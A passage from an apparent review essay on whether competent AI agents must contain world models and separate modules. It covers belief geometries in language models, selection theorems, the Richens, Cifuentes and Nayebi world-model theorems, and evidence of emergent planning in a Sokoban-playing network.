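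Some evidence comes from models trained on ordinary text. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model's activity followed one curved path as the average of the numbers changed and another, at right angles to the first, as their spread changed. This looks like factoring, except that the paths are curved. When the researchers pushed the activity in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions also became too spread out. Following the curve largely avoided this. An inspector who expected flat, independent subspaces might conclude that the model had not separated the two quantities.

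*Stories in Space* (2026) extends this approach to fiction and reports that language models' beliefs about concepts such as a character's happiness follow smooth paths through a structured space as a story unfolds.

The most direct search for belief states in a language model is *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026), which was done with support from Simplex. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. He grouped related directions in Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would.

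Thirteen groups looked promising. A triangle can also appear when three unrelated features are active at different times, so Levinson checked whether position within a group's triangle predicted the next token better than any single direction did. Five groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three randomly assembled groups did.

Only one of the five also gave a positive result when Levinson pushed the model's activity towards a corner and checked whether the text changed as expected. Its corners seemed to stand for the first, second and third person ("I", "you" and "she"). But it passed the prediction test only near the corners, where the model would be almost certain of one option, and failed in the interior, where its belief would be divided between several. Its score for changing the text was 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of one random group.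 Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary, which seems right. The groups also came from a search of the trained model, so they do not test a prediction made in advance about which variables it would represent.

#### Factoring in image models

Research on image models gives a different reason to expect factoring. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives that, to handle new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a purple banana, a model must represent an image as a sum of vectors, one for each concept, with the vectors for different concepts at right angles. In the paper's tests, widely used image models approximately met the condition on sums, and those that came closer to meeting it did better on new combinations.

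This argument applies even when nobody knows how the data arose. An investigator could test a model on new combinations of colour and shape and, if it succeeds, predict that it stores the two separately. The investigator would still have to choose the concepts. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that divides a model's activity into subspaces without a list of concepts, but its divisions are not yet fine enough.

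### Variables and functions

Even a perfectly factored representation need not be functionally modular. The network trained on data with five hidden parts could hold its belief about each part in a separate subspace, yet use the same neurons to update all five beliefs. Disabling those neurons would then harm every prediction.

Shai and colleagues relied on linear maps and counts of dimensions, which cannot show whether the network uses the information they located. Erasing one part's subspace, as Saha and colleagues did in their recurrent networks, would be a fairer test of subspace modularity.

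One function can also serve many variables. Driscoll and colleagues' networks reused one memory mechanism across several tasks, so a list of what a network must remember would not have shown how many mechanisms it had. Han and colleagues' division between language and physical reasoning is also a division between kinds of task. A complete list of the hidden variables behind human text might include the topic, the speaker's mood and whether a glass is about to fall, but it would not show whether the same neurons update all three.

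## Theorems about what capable agents must contain

Shai and colleagues could predict how a network would store its beliefs because they had built the process that generated its data. Nobody knows that process for most AI systems, but anyone can measure how well a system performs. Some researchers have therefore tried to derive an agent's internal structure from its competence alone. If every agent that can do a certain range of tasks must contain a model of its surroundings, an investigator could use test results to predict that an agent has such a model, without knowing its architecture or training. The theorems so far support predictions about what information a capable agent has, but not about whether it keeps that information in separate parts.

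### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt at such a theorem is Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. The paper proves less than its title suggests, as Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which is a rule that always gives the same action in the same situation. Conant and Ashby counted this rule as a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system.

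But the rule may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a regulator must keep the light in a photographer's darkroom constant while the weather changes outside. It can keep the shutters closed. The light never varies, so the regulator is perfect and satisfies the theorem, even though nothing in it distinguishes sunshine from rain.

The Gooder Regulator Theorem, a later repair, rules out this solution by requiring the regulator to store information before it has everything it needs to choose an action. If the photographer might ask in an hour for either darkness or daylight, a regulator that has recorded only "shutters closed" may be unable to meet the request.

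### Wentworth's selection theorems

John Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) set out a programme to find selection theorems for the kinds of agent that natural selection, training or economic competition tends to produce. He was most interested in whether such agents have separate modules for their model of the world, their goals and their search for good actions. He expected this of large agents in sufficiently complex environments, but he knew of no general theorem about modularity. The 2022 project on the causes of modularity took up part of this question.

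One of his reasons is that training can settle in advance only the choices that suit every situation the agent will face. When the best choice varies with something the agent can observe, the agent does better by working out the choice on the spot. Agents in varied environments should therefore contain some kind of search, and a researcher could estimate how varied the environment is before inspecting the agent.

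Another reason to expect modularity is that training more easily finds broad solutions, in which small changes to the parameters do little harm. Wentworth argued that modular systems are broad in this sense because many changes inside a module don't alter its effect on the other modules. However, a large network without modules may also have many parameters that hardly matter, so a broad solution need not be modular.

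He supported the argument with a calculation that seems to point the other way. Suppose that moving two parameters by x and y from their best values lowers performance by

½(x² + y² + 2rxy),

where r is the strength of the interaction between them. Wentworth measured the width of the peak by a determinant, here 1 − r², and concluded that the peak is broadest when the interaction is small. But a larger determinant means a narrower peak. The area in which performance stays within a given distance of the best is proportional to 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1 without interaction and about 2.3 when r = 0.9. Interaction broadens the peak because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other. Wentworth called his arguments about broad peaks "hand-wavy", and this one gives no reason to expect modules.

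### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a much stronger result about world models. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent sees the current state completely, has at least two possible actions and follows a deterministic policy.

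The agent also receives a goal, which can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

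The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof relies on goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible outcomes. For example, an investigator asks a robot to push a sticky door ten times, and each push has a 0.3 probability of opening it. The robot succeeds if it first rings a bell and the door then opens at most k times, or if it first flashes a light and the door then opens more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it is aiming for.

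| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Light |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Light |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Bell |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Bell |

A capable robot switches from the light to the bell at k = 3, so the investigator estimates P as 3/10. The robot doesn't have to be perfect. At k = 2, the worse option has 62% of the better option's chance of success, so any robot with a failure rate below 38% must still choose the light. The investigator only needs to see the robot's first action each time, not whether it pushes the door.

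Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening signal uses one, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error at that depth is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.11. The bound falls slowly with depth, so guaranteeing an error of 0.01 for the same P and δ would require a depth of about 5,600.

The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events, so it would give little help to an investigator who wants to know whether an agent has learned about a rare disaster. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, there is a 78% chance of no accident in 25 attempts. Even a perfect agent would therefore bet on no accidents, as it would if accidents were impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited goals need not learn about such events.

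#### Agents with only immediate goals

The argument fails for an agent whose goals concern only the next state. An agent with one press to turn on a light needs to know only which of two buttons is more likely to work. The same button is best whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy that puts no limits on what those probabilities could be. Competence implies a world model only if the agent can pursue goals that take several steps.

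#### A test with 20 states

They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the probabilities recovered from the agents' choices.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
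|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked well. With 10,000 steps, the error barely fell beyond a depth of 50, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from gaps in the agents' own knowledge.

However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether an agent would develop one without being built to.

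### Random choices and hidden states

Many real agents choose partly at random, and few can see everything relevant about their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the bell and the light would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents, with the maximum error rising from about 0.11 to 0.19 when P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and there are 25 attempts.

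The extension to hidden states is less informative than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true state, even if the agent cannot see it. Since there is no time limit, a blindfolded robot can push the door ten times by wandering and acting at random until it has done so. Only its first choice, between the bell and the light, depends on knowing P. Cifuentes points out that an agent could achieve such a goal without realising it, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. For instance, if every state looked the same, the probabilities would make no difference to its decisions.

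Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are enough to recover the model from a deterministic agent. Each offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the sticky door opens with probability 0.3, one opening is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). An optimal robot's choices would therefore show that P lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. The theorem then applies to less general agents, since they need to be good at far fewer kinds of goal.

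### From bets to memory

Nayebi handles hidden states by defining goals in terms of what the agent will observe, which avoids the problem of the blindfolded robot. Each test specifies some actions and a possible result, such as "walk to the laboratory and turn the handle, and the door will open". The agent bets on whether the result will occur, and then the actions take place. Agents may choose at random, and the theorems require a limit on their average failure rate rather than good performance on every goal.

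Suppose the result has probability p, and let m be the distance between p and one half. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its failure rate on that test is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For a result with a 75% chance, m = 0.25 and the fraction is 2/3. An agent that makes the worse bet 3% of the time wins 73.5% of the time instead of 75%. That is 2% fewer wins, so its failure rate is 2%. An agent with a low failure rate must therefore choose the better bet most of the time, except when the result is close to a coin toss.

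Simple bets show only which side of 50% a probability lies on, so an agent that puts the chance at 60% behaves like one that puts it at 90%. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The winning chance at which the agent switches to the lottery reveals its estimate. With ten different lotteries and an average failure rate of 1%, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the recovered estimate is at most 0.15.

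Even then, we can infer only so much from an agent's competence. Suppose that in one world a hidden coin flip decides whether a lamp lights up, whichever of two buttons the agent presses. In another world, the second button reverses the coin's effect. Each button works half the time in both worlds, so the best predictions of future results are the same in both. But if the first button has just lit the lamp, the second would also have lit it in the first world and would have failed in the second. An agent can therefore be perfect at predicting the results of its actions without knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently.

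#### When two histories call for opposite bets

The memory theorem is about two histories that end with the same observation. In one, the delivery robot saw someone lock the laboratory, and in the other it saw someone unlock it. The robot is now in the corridor, where both situations look the same. Suppose the door has a 25% chance of opening in the first case and 75% in the second.

If the robot's memory is identical in both cases, it must have the same probability q of betting that the door will open. It makes the worse bet with probability q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, so on average it makes the worse bet half the time, whatever q is. Its average failure rate over the two cases is then 1/3. A robot with a low failure rate can't confuse many pairs of this kind.

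To state this generally, let γ be the minimum distance from 50% in both histories, on opposite sides, and define

c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

Each case consists of a pair of histories and a test. Aliasing is the share of cases in which the test calls for opposite bets on the two histories but the agent's memory is the same for both. It is at most 2δ/c(γ), where δ is now the average failure rate over the pairs. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 3%.

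The same reasoning applies if a change in the situation reverses the best bet. Suppose the door is usually open on working days and locked on holidays. If a capable robot can't tell from the corridor which kind of day it is, it must remember. Nayebi compares such persistent variables to emotions, which influence many decisions at once, but doesn't claim that the agent would feel anything.

### What the modularity corollary proves

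Nayebi derives informational modularity by dividing the tests into separate blocks, such as tests about doors and tests about batteries. If a block makes up a share p of the tests, then within that block

aliasing ≤ 2δ / (p × c(γ)).

With four equal blocks, p = 0.25. If γ = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.02/(0.25 × 2/3), or 12%. This is four times the limit for all the tests together because the agent's failures might all fall in one block. An average failure rate of 1% could mean 4% on doors and none on anything else.

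The limit weakens as the number of blocks grows. With 100 equal blocks and the same failure rate, it is 300%, which rules nothing out. A general-purpose system that handles thousands of kinds of task would need an extremely low failure rate for the corollary to constrain its memory for each kind.

Even a perfect agent need not have separate parts. The corollary applies the memory theorem to one block at a time and doesn't constrain how the memory for doors relates to the memory for batteries. An agent that stored its whole history as a single record would have no aliasing in any block, and neither would the robot that remembers the door and the battery as a single number.

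Nayebi nevertheless lists "modular specialization" among the features that should emerge in capable systems of any design, and calls these features "inevitable structural consequences of task competence". That may be true of trained networks, but it doesn't follow from the corollary. Proving that the parts separate would require a further premise that mixing carries a penalty. The noise in Qian and colleagues' work and the energy demands in Dorrell and colleagues' could supply that penalty, but only in systems subject to them.

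#### Why convergence does not help

Another of Nayebi's results concerns two agents that face the same tests, have failure rates approaching zero, and remember only the distinctions that the tests require. Their memories must match up to an invertible recoding, meaning that each can be translated into the other without loss. This supports the idea that capable systems converge, though comparisons of trained models give mixed evidence for it.

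But an invertible recoding can create or remove modules. The robot's single number can be translated exactly into two separate stores and back, so the two designs are equivalent under the theorem, even though only a robot with separate stores could lose one fact and keep the other. The theorem therefore supports a prediction about what the robot's memory contains, but not about whether that memory is divided into modules.

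The condition that agents remember only what the tests require is also hard to meet. A language model violates it by remembering a character's eye colour when no test depends on it. Trained networks often keep information they don't need, so two equally capable networks could differ even in what they remember.

### A model that is not a component

Richens and colleagues' theorem has a similar gap. It shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities, but not that any part of the agent stores them. In principle, an agent could consist of an enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal. An investigator could extract an accurate world model from it by asking about bells and lights, even though no entry would be a probability and the agent would never predict anything before acting.

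Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. They also conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning one that avoids learning how the world works. The theorem supports this conclusion as a claim about information, since the agent must have acquired the encoded information somehow. It gives no reason to expect that training will produce a separate simulator that an inspector could find and disable.

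For some purposes, such as checking what an agent knows about its environment, this information is all an investigator needs. Extracting the model from the agent's choices avoids a common problem with inspection, where the inspector's tools may supply knowledge the agent lacks. It also works when the agent's owner keeps the weights secret. But it could miss knowledge that the agent has but uses badly, which inspecting the agent's internal activity might find.

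### Planning in a Sokoban agent

To learn whether an agent plans, researchers have to look at how it reaches its decisions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a grid with walls. A misplaced box can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. The network had no built-in component for predicting the effects of its moves. It had three layers, each arranged as an 8 × 8 grid like the board, and it updated all of them three times before every move.

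The researchers chose what to look for before examining the network's activity. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends mainly on the squares next to it, so they expected any plan to consist of information about individual squares. For each square, they proposed looking for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They also expected the information about each square to be at the matching position in the network's grid.

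Both expectations held. Linear classifiers predicted the two items far more accurately from the activity at a single position than from the board itself, and adding the activity at neighbouring positions hardly helped. The items were present in all three layers. Across the whole board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although these plans often contained mistakes.

The network seemed to build these routes step by step, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some examples, it first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five moves before acting. During training, its representations of plans emerged together with its ability to solve extra puzzles when given this added time.

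To test whether the plans influenced behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activity to represent the long route, and counted how often it solved the puzzle that way. For comparison, they made random changes of similar size.

| Layer | Player's route: planned change | Player's route: random change | Box's route: planned change | Box's route: random change |
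|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect of random changes on the player's route varied widely, so 30% is only a rough baseline. Even so, the differences are good evidence that the network uses the plans to choose its moves, especially the plans in the third layer.

The Richens theorem could not have predicted this result. It requires that the agent can always return to an earlier state, but some Sokoban moves are irreversible. The network also had only one kind of goal. Moreover, the theorem concerns knowledge of the environment, whereas Bush and colleagues mainly found representations of the agent's own future moves and their effects on the boxes. Wentworth's argument about search fits the result better. Every puzzle has a different layout, so no fixed sequence of moves would work for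 all, and the network has to find a route after seeing the board.

The findings do not confirm his expectation of separate modules for the world model, goals and search. The plans appeared in every layer rather than in one planning region. Separate modules could still exist as different directions in the same activity. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

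Changing a plan also tests something different from removing the ability to plan. To look for a planning module, researchers could erase the directions that represent future moves and check whether the network still represents the positions of the boxes and walls. They would then need to erase its representation of the walls and check whether it still searches for routes, even though those routes would now run through the walls. If each ability survived the loss of the other, this double dissociation would be evidence that the network has separate parts for planning and for representing the board.
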